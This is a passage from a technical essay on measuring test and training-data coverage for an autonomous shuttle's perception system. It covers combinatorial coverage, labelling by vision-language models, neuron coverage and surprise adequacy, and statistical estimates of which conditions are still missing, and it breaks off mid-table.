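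Covering larger combinations takes more tests. For the child-crossing scenario, PICT needed 21 tests to cover all pairs, 73 for all triples and 210 for all combinations of four. Covering all triples is practical in a simulator, and a team that can do it probably should. The shuttle's 12 tests contain 20 triples each, so they cover at most 240 of the 540 triples.

### Random drives and a forgotten attribute

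Ordinary driving can't be relied on to cover every pair. When Gladisch and colleagues drew tests at random from their list, sets of 21 missed about 28 of the 321 pairs on average, and sets of 50 missed about three. Even sets of 100 occasionally missed one or two. Real driving would do worse, because these draws presumably gave rare values the same chance as common ones.

The researchers also examined what happens when a team forgets an attribute. Their model of roads and lanes had 15 attributes, and covering every pair of attribute values took 420 tests. They then added road friction, with four levels. If all the earlier tests had used normal friction, the team needed 63 more tests. If friction had varied at random in the earlier tests, the team needed no more tests in nine out of ten trials.

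A team therefore benefits from letting unlisted conditions vary, for instance by not wiping the lens before every session. When the team later adds lens state to its list, the old recordings count towards coverage only if somebody can still work it out from them, which is a reason to store the raw images.

Gladisch and colleagues measured public data sets. These lacked detailed records of conditions, so the researchers used labelled objects instead, with one yes-or-no attribute for each class of object.

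| Images | Number | Pairs to cover | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 2,307 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 464 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
| Audi's driving data set | 10,557 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

The Cityscapes validation images contain no tunnels, so testing on them cannot reveal whether a model fails in tunnels. In the Audi set, "rain dirt" was among the three classes with the most gaps. Some gaps are harmless. It does not matter, for example, that the recording car's own body is visible in every image. The percentages describe which objects appear together, so even 100% would not mean the data included fog or low sun.

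### Comparing training data with live data

A team can also compare two sets of recordings directly, without first working out which combinations are possible. *Systematic Training and Testing* calls this measure set difference combinatorial coverage. For live and training data it is

difference = (t-way combinations in the live data but not in the training data) / (t-way combinations in the live data)

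A difference of 0 means that the training data contain every combination met on the road, and 1 means that they contain none. Suppose a lorry splashes the lens of a shuttle run by the operator with good weather data. That drive contains 15 pairs, and the training data lack the five that include the half-soiled lens, so the difference is 5/15, or 33%. If the closure feed is also stale, nine of the 15 pairs are new and the difference is 60%. The operator can compute the difference after every drive and review the drives with the highest values first, if the shuttle logs its lens state and the age of its feed.

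The same measure can compare test data with training data. A value of 0 then means the network has trained on every combination in the tests, so the tests cannot measure how it handles a new one. A team can test this by holding some combinations out of training.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that the difference predicts mistakes better after a network has learned which examples are similar. This would be useful for the shuttle, because a new combination that resembles familiar ones may be harmless.

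### Who labels the images?

All these measures require a record of the conditions in each drive, but images rarely come with labels for glare or dirt. Engineers can determine some conditions without images. Software can calculate the sun's position relative to the camera from the time and the shuttle's location and heading, and the age of the closure list from the stored messages. A rain gauge or weather radar can supply the precipitation. For fog, dust, standing water and the condition of the lens, a person or a model usually has to classify the images.

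Companies increasingly use vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, to label the conditions in their data. *X-World* (2026), a driving world model, gets most of its 50 environmental labels from a vision-language model. The labels fall into 11 groups, including weather, lighting and road surface, but none of the groups concerns the lens. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) does have labels for lens flare, droplets on the lens and motion blur.

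Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, measured how well such models recognise 232 elements of an ODD, using ten images of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 73% overall and 72% of the "trigger conditions", which include hard-to-read signs. For weather, the three strongest models scored between 69% and 77%, and a smaller open model scored 32%. GPT-4o found 40% of the elements when given a plain list of labels, but 73% when given definitions, reasoning steps and a separate request for each of five groups. Asking it to check its own answers to the plain list reduced the score to 36%.

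Ünal and colleagues consider this too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving but good enough for offline audits with human oversight. Their images were mostly taken by day and chosen to show each element clearly, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary fleet recordings. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tested three small open models on a harder set of 800 real images from northern Europe. The table shows how often the best of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, identified the weather correctly.

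| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The other two models recognised light fog at night in 4% and 5% of images. Part of the problem is that the labels are ambiguous. Qwen labelled 53 of the 200 clear images "snow", and in 47 of those it also labelled the road snow-covered, so "snow" may refer to snow on the ground. A team that used these labels could believe it had recordings of falling snow when it had only recorded a snow-covered street on a clear night.

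False alarms distort a count most when the condition is rare. Suppose 100 images out of 100,000 show a soiled lens. A model that finds 73% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones returns 73 soiled images and 999 clean ones. The operator would think it had over a thousand examples, but 93% of them would be wrong. At five seconds an image, a person can check all 1,072 and remove the false alarms in only an hour and a half. The 27 missed images are much harder to find because they are mixed in with nearly 99,000 clean ones.

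### SCOUT

Running a large model on every drive is slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to estimate coverage, using 90,000 short scenes from the fleet of the robotics company Nuro. The labels cover 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path.

The researchers first labelled 10,000 scenes, mostly with an automated tool that experts had designed. They used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which then labelled the other 80,000 scenes. Finally, they trained a small network, SCOUT, to reproduce that model's labels. SCOUT takes as input the internal features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the images again.

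| Labeller | F1 score | Time per scene | Time for 90,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | | 10–15 minutes | 15,000–22,500 hours |
| Vision-language model | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds | 72 days |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds | 8 days |

The F1 score combines the share of a labeller's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT loses little accuracy and takes about a tenth of the time. But both scores measure agreement with the first labels, which were largely automated, so SCOUT could also have learned the mistakes of the tool that produced them.

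SCOUT doesn't label weather or lens state. A team could train a similar network to do so, but the perception software that supplies its input learns to find cars despite rain and dirt, and may therefore discard the information a dirt detector needs. The team should test the network on a few hundred hand-labelled drives before relying on it.

### How many examples, and of what?

So far a single example has been enough to fill a cell, meaning one combination of values. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let experts ask for more where it matters. The experts give every value a weight, and the number of examples a cell needs is the product of its values' weights. If n is the number of examples in a cell and w the number it needs, then

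projection coverage = (sum of the smaller of n and w over all cells) / (sum of w over all cells)

The cells can be pairs, triples or larger combinations. Suppose the shuttle team gives the half-soiled lens a weight of 3, the wet road 2 and everything else 1. The pair "wet road, half-soiled lens" then needs six examples (3 × 2), and a team with two gets credit for two. Ten thousand drives on a dry road with a clean lens add only one point, because that pair needs only one example, so more of the same driving cannot raise the score.

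Cheng and colleagues count pairs or triples of attribute values because the number of full combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Twenty attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. In a small demonstration with six attributes, the researchers started with five images, and their software chose and generated six more to cover every possible pair. It left out one impossible pair, a car driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. A team that fills gaps with generated images should count them separately from real ones, because they may differ from real images just as artificial mud may differ from real mud.

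The choice of weights can completely change the result. Suppose 1 drive in 1,000 has a lens that isn't clean and, independently, 1 in 1,000 has a feed that isn't fresh. The operator's weather recordings then get the following scores on full combinations.

| Weight of each combination | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11% |
| How often it occurs | 99.8% |
| How often it occurs × expected harm | 33% |

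The last row assumes that someone gets hurt on one drive in a million under covered conditions and on one in a thousand under uncovered ones. Weighting by frequency alone is dangerous here because recording a rare condition barely raises measured coverage, as the second row shows. A probabilistic ODD can supply the frequencies, but the harm figures are mostly guesses. Equal weights need neither, so they are better for finding gaps. The team can then use frequency and harm to decide which gaps to fill first.

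A team can calculate the minimum number of tests each pair needs. If a system passes 59 independent tests of a pair, the team can reject a failure rate of 5% or more at the 5% significance level. Running each of the shuttle's 12 tests 59 times, on different streets and in different traffic, takes 708 drives and tests every pair at least 59 times.

There is no such formula for training data. The team can train the network with 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples of a condition and see where its performance on held-back examples stops improving. The number of examples needed may be small, as it was for late camera data in Zoox's detector. For both training and testing, the team should count drives instead of images, because images from the same drive are very similar.

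## Does coverage measured inside a neural network reveal missing conditions?

The coverage measures described so far need a list of conditions and a record of which ones each drive contained. Since 2017, researchers have proposed measures that need neither. To compute them, engineers run the test inputs through the network and record the outputs of its neurons, the small computing units that make up each layer. If some neurons never respond, the tests may lack a kind of input that matters. Such measures can flag an image that is unusual for the network, but a high coverage score is poor evidence that the tests or the training data include rare conditions.

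### From lines of code to neurons

Software testers record which lines of a program their tests execute. Suppose the shuttle's conventional software has a line that stops the vehicle when the closure feed is absent. If no test executes that line, no test has included an absent feed, and a programmer can find the missing condition by reading the code.

A neural network offers no such clue, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, showed this with 15 networks, three of which steer cars. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute all of the code. The researchers proposed counting neurons instead:

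neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t. With t set to 0.75, on outputs scaled from 0 to 1, ten images covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the steering networks.

Measuring coverage inside a network relies on the idea that different content activates different neurons. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, each image activated roughly 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, while two images of different digits had only 46.

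DeepXplore also generates tests. It changes an image step by step until several networks trained for the same task disagree about it, while trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The program can also add small black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. But searching for disagreements accounted for much of its success at finding failures. In three runs on handwritten digits, it found fewer failures when it also tried to increase neuron coverage (776 compared with 871 in the first run), although its images were more varied.

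### Full coverage from two clear-day images

An illustrative network with three neurons shows how little a perfect score can mean. The threshold is 0.5.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, open street | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clear day, parked van | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Half-soiled lens | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The open street activates A and B, and the van activates A and C, so these two clear-day images reach 100% coverage. The muddy image also activates A and C, so adding it doesn't raise coverage, and a team that stopped at 100% would not look for it.

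Larger networks can also reach full coverage quickly and from few starting images. Starting from 12 road images, DeepXplore took about 10 to 12 seconds to activate every neuron it counted in each steering network. It left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Those 12 images cannot contain every combination of weather, light and lens state on the shuttle's list.

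The score also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), unaltered road images covered 78% of one steering network's neurons at a threshold of 0 and 0.7% at a threshold of 0.75.

### Sections, boundaries and pairs

*DeepGauge* (2018) replaced the single threshold with each neuron's range. The tester records the lowest and highest output of every neuron on the training data, then divides each range into k equal sections. K-multisection coverage is the share of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach.

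Suppose each of the three neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, so there are 15 sections in total. The two clear-day images reach six of them, or 40%. The muddy image adds one more because neuron B's output falls into its lowest section for the first time.

The muddy image also raises C to 1.2, above its highest value in training. *DeepGauge* defines two measures for values outside the training range. Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions below and above each neuron's range, so the muddy image covers one region out of six. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so the image covers one out of three.

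The mud does change these scores. But a night scene or a black lorry close to the camera could also push C to 1.2, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. The remaining gaps are even harder to interpret, because a crew can't work out what to record from "neuron C has never been between 0.2 and 0.6" the way it could from "wet road, half-soiled lens".

Boundary coverage can't reveal gaps in the training data by itself either. Its ranges come from that data, so the training images score zero by definition. The score can rise only when someone supplies a new image.

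*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter criterion from conventional software. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the shuttle is moving", testers must show that each condition can change the decision on its own. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

The network version, sign-sign coverage, applies this to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. A pair is covered when switching from one input to another changes the signs of both neurons but of no other neuron in the first one's layer. A layer of 100 neurons followed by one of 50 has 5,000 such pairs. Sign-sign coverage requires more tests than neuron coverage, but an uncovered pair is no easier to translate into a road condition than an uncovered neuron.

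*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates all of these scores and tests it on several networks, including TaxiNet, which helps guide aircraft on the ground. The scores are therefore fairly easy to calculate, but deciding what to do with them is harder.

### Surprise

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) argues that counting active neurons reveals too little about any single input. It instead proposes two versions of a score for how far an input's neuron outputs lie from those of the training data.

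The likelihood version estimates how densely the training data fill the region around the new input's outputs:

surprise = −log(estimated density)

With natural logarithms, every tenfold drop in density adds 2.3 to the surprise. The distance version is for classifiers:

surprise = a / b

The tester measures a, the distance from the new input to the nearest training example of the class the network assigned to that input. They also measure b, the distance from that training example to the nearest example from any other class.

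Suppose the two clear-day images in the table are the only training examples, labelled "open road" and "obstacle", and the network classifies the muddy image as "obstacle". The muddy image's outputs are 0.57 from the van's, and the van's are 0.87 from the open street's, so the surprise is 0.57 divided by 0.87, or 0.66. Another clear-day van with outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 would score only 0.11. The likelihood version also suits a network that outputs a steering angle, but the distance version doesn't, because there are no classes to compare.

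Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into bands and counts how many bands the tests reach. With ten bands between 0 and 2, the muddy lens and the second van fall into different bands, so together they cover 20% of the bands. The tester has to choose the upper limit, because an irrelevant input can have an arbitrarily high score. For example, a photograph of a kitchen would score high even though the shuttle will never drive in a kitchen.

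### Do higher scores go with more failures?

The early papers mostly tested their measures on adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Adding such examples to a test set usually raised its coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, disputed that this shows coverage helps to find faults. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that these measures define, while natural inputs occupied very little of it. A search designed to make a network fail will succeed almost anywhere in that space, so its success is little evidence that coverage helps. In their initial experiments with natural inputs, the number of misclassified inputs in a test set did not correlate with its coverage.

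That paper was short, with preliminary results, and it drew replies. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* reports results that contradict the finding on natural inputs. However, those results come from its own comparison of combinations between two data sets, and it acknowledges that the criticism may hold for DeepGauge. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of the paths by which a network reaches a decision, and reports that its coverage scores respond to natural errors as well as adversarial ones.

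*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that counting errors can also mislead, because many wrong answers may have one cause. If the shuttle's network fails on 200 images from a single muddy drive, the team has found only one missing condition. The researchers therefore grouped similar failures before comparing them with coverage.

In a much larger test, Harel-Canada and colleagues extended two standard attack methods with a term that increases neuron coverage, then generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used eight networks, including two that steer cars. Across the eight networks, two attack methods and four thresholds, they calculated 64 correlations for each property they examined. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

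| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| More successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| More evenly spread predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

For the steering networks, no correlation between coverage and successful attacks was above 0.30. When the researchers altered one set of digit images to raise coverage by about 40%, 45% of all the network's answers became "8". Images of an 8 activate many neurons, so making other digits look like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

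Coverage-guided programs can generate images that are useless as tests of real conditions. Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the output of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, a similar program for steering networks. Many detailed road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angle as the correct answer, even though nobody could steer from such an image. An all-white frame might represent extreme glare, but then the correct response is to detect the glare and slow down.

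As the researchers pushed harder for coverage, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%, because the program was optimizing for two goals at once. This is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about whether a low score on ordinary recordings can reveal a gap, and Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless.

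### Replication and retraining

Gradient-based attacks may be a better source of training data than coverage-guided tests. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods. Gradient-based attacks, which calculate how to change each pixel to increase the network's error, found more defects, and retraining on the resulting inputs made networks more robust.

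*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study, extended it to a larger network and higher-resolution images, and confirmed the main result. It also confirmed that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided programs had found. The two kinds of program seem to find different failures, so the coverage-guided kind can still be useful despite being weaker.

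Both studies concern deliberately generated failures, so a more relevant test for the shuttle is *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust* (2022), which used natural image transformations and corruptions as well as adversarial examples. It found several thousand cases in which an altered image made a person detector perform much worse. Retraining on such cases improved detection scores by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the type of alteration. But the researchers found no evidence that the coverage measures contributed to the improvement. A team could have generated the same blurred and darkened images from a list of corruptions without measuring neuron coverage.

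*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network with high coverage is not necessarily robust. It also found that coverage measures correlate with each other. Calculating five of them therefore gives a team much less evidence than five independent measures would.

### The debate in 2026

Researchers have continued to invent coverage measures. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen. It says they are based on the expectation that a network is more likely to make errors on unfamiliar inputs when those inputs produce neuron states that are rare on familiar ones.

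NLC (2023), one of the more successful recent measures, drops thresholds and sections and measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary, alone and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it doesn't behave like a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower the score. In their example, a neuron has outputs of 10 and −10 on two tests, which gives a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the original two tests are still included.

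NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If they come last, the program ignores them and the score stays at 100. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

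In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined this question in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They tested several coverage measures on models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2, and separated two explanations for a rise in coverage. Starting with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, they made one set of altered texts that the model still got right and another that it got wrong. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did.

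The table shows how much each set raised coverage in encoder models such as BERT.

| Measure | Harmless changes | Changes that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Sections, k = 100 | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Boundary coverage | 19.3 points | 19.8 points |

Boundary coverage reacts strongly to a harmful misspelling, but almost as strongly to a harmless one. Across all measures and models, errors added only about 0.32% more coverage than harmless changes. Many differences were statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is far too small to help a tester find failures.

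The measures did better at detecting variety. In 44 of 56 comparisons, they correctly ranked a set of varied texts above sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample. A shuttle team could use them to notice that its 500 drives are nearly all alike. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object to treating such rankings as a test of coverage, because a varied set does not necessarily cover more. The measures also would not show the team which conditions are missing, and the team could probably detect the similarity more easily from the dates and places of the drives.

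Ren and colleagues worked with text, and the best evidence on driving concerns older steering networks and person detectors, so large driving networks may behave differently. But nobody has yet shown that a high score on any of these measures means a test set is adequate, and the more recent studies give less reason to expect it than *DeepXplore* did.

### Choosing which drives to label

Defenders of these measures can reasonably make a more modest claim, that the measures can help engineers choose which data to label. If the shuttle fleet records 2,000 drives a week and the staff can label 50, they could use surprise scores to pick the 50. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) reports that researchers have used the scores to find inputs that the training data represent poorly and to select examples for retraining.

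In the original study, Kim and colleagues improved a network's accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5% by retraining it on examples with a wide range of surprise. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much retraining would improve accuracy on muddy images.

There is also a cheaper competitor. A classifier gives a probability for each class, and a team can calculate its uncertainty directly:

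uncertainty = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If the network gives "open road" 99% and "obstacle" 1%, the uncertainty score is 0.02. At 55% and 45%, it is about 0.50, so that image ranks near the top. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) compared such scores with neuron coverage and surprise, both for ranking tests and for choosing data to label. The simple scores performed very well against the more elaborate ones, which makes uncertainty a good starting point for a team that needs to rank inputs.

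Uncertainty can miss rare conditions, though, because a network can be confident when it is wrong. If mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, the network may classify the road as open with 99% confidence. The surprise score could still be high, since the neuron outputs may be unusual. Standard test sets contain little mud, so average results on them don't show which score is better at finding it. The team can test this by mixing 20 drives recorded with a dirty lens into 2,000 ordinary ones and counting how many of the 20 rank in the top 50 under each score.

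### Noticing an unfamiliar input

Surprise scores might also help detect conditions that engineers haven't listed. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these scores to separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. On handwritten digits, it separated some attacks perfectly. On small colour photographs, it ranked a random adversarial example above a random ordinary image up to 94.5% of the time. However, the classifier was trained on examples of each attack, and engineers would have no such examples for unlisted conditions. Weiss and colleagues tested surprise on unfamiliar inputs, also using handwritten digits, and reproduced part of the original results.

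The calculation can be slow because the distance version compares each new image with the training examples. With a million examples and ten images a second, the shuttle would need up to ten million comparisons every second. Weiss and colleagues released a version that cuts the time by up to 97%. Even so, running the calculation in the depot after the day's drives is easier, and a false alarm there wastes a few seconds of somebody's time instead of causing an unnecessary stop in traffic.

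A person has to look at the surprising images and name what is unusual about them. One drive may score highly because of mud on the lens, another because of a carnival float, and a third because a shop has painted its front orange. Only the mud belongs on the operator's list of conditions. Once it is listed as "half-soiled lens", the team can search older recordings for it, add artificial mud to others, and count how often it occurs with rain and low sun. Measures inside the network are most useful when they draw attention to a condition that the hazard analysts forgot.

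Coverage measures can reveal a condition missing from the training data only if a vehicle has recorded it. If the shuttle has never driven with a dirty lens, its recordings contain no images taken through one, so no calculation on them can flag such an image as surprising.

Some dangerous inputs are also unlikely to produce unusual activity in the network. Thick fog can remove the edges and shapes that most neurons respond to, which may leave their outputs much like those for an empty road. A frozen frame and an hour-old closure list also look ordinary. The team should test the alarm with each of these inputs before relying on it, and keep the separate checks on data age regardless of the alarm's score.

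## How can a team estimate what its list still lacks?

The shuttle's operator can count its recordings to find which listed conditions they lack. Counting can't reveal a condition that is missing from the list itself, such as the turned camera bracket before the hazard analysis found it. Statisticians have methods, many of which come from counting animal species, that estimate how much a search has missed but don't identify what it missed.

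### Conditions seen only once

Suppose the operator sorts 1,000 drives by condition, with one kind per drive ("ordinary" is also a kind), and 12 kinds appear on exactly one drive each. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next drive shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / drives = 12/1,000 = 1.2%

The reason is clear if a team removes one drive at a time and checks whether its kind appears among the other 999. For 12 of the drives it doesn't, so each of those would have been a surprise. The statistician I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing with the idea, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). The formula needs no assumption about how common each kind is, but *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate varies a lot in small samples, so a search that relies on it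 can stop too early. With only 12 such kinds, chance alone could easily put the estimate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.9%.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) distinguishes between the chance that a drive meets a condition missing from the list and the number of conditions missing. A 1.2% chance per drive could mean 12 missing conditions that each occur on 1 drive in 1,000, or 1,200 that each occur on 1 in 100,000. A team could hope to find the 12 by driving more, but not the 1,200.

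The formula assumes that drives are independent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that unusual events such as extreme weather, clock changes and Halloween costumes often affect many vehicles at once. If ten shuttles drive through the town's only dust storm of the year, dust counts as seen ten times and adds nothing to the estimate, although the operator has met just one storm. Counting days instead of drives reduces this error.

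Somebody also has to recognise a new kind of condition when it occurs. For example, an hour-old list of road closures looks like a fresh one, so an operator who never checks the list's age would record drives that used it as ordinary.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides conditions. Two drives with a half-soiled lens count as the same condition, unless the team records where the mud sits, in which case they may count as two. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) calculates how much of a system's use falls into states with fewer than five examples. The result was about 95% both for wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. But the wearable figure comes from an especially fine division of tilt and movement. The calculation also used observed frequencies, which give an unseen state a probability of zero, so the 95% shows how thin the data were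 on states already seen and is little help in estimating missing ones.

### Checking every evening

A team that recalculates the estimate every evening and stops once it falls below 1% will tend to stop when the estimate is too low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The bound applies to new kinds of failure, and a team may count a failure as new if existing fixes would not address it.

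The method works like a bet against the claim that the chance of a new failure is still at least 1%. The gambler starts with $1. In a simplified version, each drive without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each new failure multiplies it by 0.01. If the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If no drive produces a new failure, the money reaches $20 after 302 drives, and the team can then stop.

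A single check planned in advance would take 299 drives, so in this simple case daily checking adds almost no drives. Early testing usually turns up many failures, so the full method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting points. It therefore needs a longer quiet run. Li and colleagues tried the method on recordings of AI coding agents, where it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated checks. They did not test it on vehicles.

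### Two lists and their overlap

Capture-recapture needs no driving at all. Biologists use it to count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams analyse the shuttle separately. One lists 60 conditions, the other lists 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of everything, its 50 conditions are half of the total:

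total ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 conditions, so about 20 of an estimated 100 are missing. Even if every assumption holds, the estimated total has a range of roughly 84 to 116 because of chance.

Independence is the assumption that usually fails. Suppose 200 conditions exist, but 100 of them would never occur to either team because all the members are camera engineers. The two lists could still contain 60 and 50 conditions with 30 in common, which gives an estimate of 100. Teams that think alike therefore underestimate the total.

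Teams with different specialities can get an estimate that is too high. If one team looks mainly at the camera and the other at the street, their lists might share only 10 conditions, which suggests 300 in all. The teams also have to agree on what counts as a match, which is difficult when entries are vague. The estimate is most useful as a warning that conditions are missing. A small overlap between two teams with the same assignment is a good reason to bring in a third, but a large overlap is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

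### How long until everything has turned up?

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many packets of stickers a child must buy to fill an album. Similarly, if each drive shows one of 50 equally common kinds of condition, it takes 225 drives on average to see them all. When some kinds are much rarer than the rest, the number of drives needed depends almost entirely on the rarest. If one of the 50 occurs on only 1 drive in 1,000, it takes 1,000 drives on average to see that kind, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With ten kinds that rare, it takes about 5,300 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten.

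*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for when to stop collecting samples. The team takes the known scenario types and their frequencies, adds one hypothetical undiscovered type, and simulates random draws until every type has appeared. If the team has already collected more samples than such a run needs, it can stop.

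In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table shows how many samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing every type, for three frequencies of the hypothetical type.

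| Known types | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer: 45 invented types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer: 30 invented types, half of them very rare | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg: 64 categories | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg: 128 categories | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg: 253 categories | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer categories need more data, and say this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types hardly mattered. The two results are more compatible than Roßberg and colleagues suggest, because the amount of data needed depends on whether the list already includes types rarer than the hypothetical one, and finer division creates such types. In the last column, the hypothetical type is so rare that it determines the required sample size in all five rows, which is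 around 300,000.

In their worked example, Hauer and colleagues assume 50,000 samples of the 45 types. At 99% confidence, the rule requires 46,561 samples for a hypothetical type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, so the team may stop sampling. For a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the rule requires 512,982 samples, so the team must continue.

This guarantee covers each missing type separately. Suppose there were 1,000 further types, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Each would fall below the first threshold, but together they would make up 1% of traffic. After 50,000 samples, about 600 of them would still be missing. About 300 others would have appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would put the chance that the next sample belongs to an unseen type at about 0.6%.

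Hauer and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule assumes independent samples and that more driving in the flatlands won't reveal what happens in the mountains. For the highD results, they balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which distorts the frequencies the rule depends on. The categories also describe only positions and speeds, so no number of samples could reveal that mud is missing.

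de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, asked a narrower question: whether a team has seen enough variety within one known activity. From 60 hours of driving by 20 people they extracted about 2,800 braking manoeuvres, each described by its average deceleration, drop in speed and final speed. They then estimated how far the measured distribution of these values was likely to be from the true one. To reach an error of 0.003 on their scale, about 800 manoeuvres were enough if deceleration was independent of the two speed values. Without that assumption, they needed about 28,000.

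This one modelling assumption changed the answer 35-fold. For rare manoeuvres, De Gelder and colleagues suggest a stricter error limit of around 0.001. Extending their fitted curves that far gives a rough estimate of about 54,000 manoeuvres with the assumption and 13 million without it. They left missing scenario classes to later work.

### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that driving until something goes wrong and then fixing it may never make a vehicle safe enough. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets a dangerous surprise every million miles.

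| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
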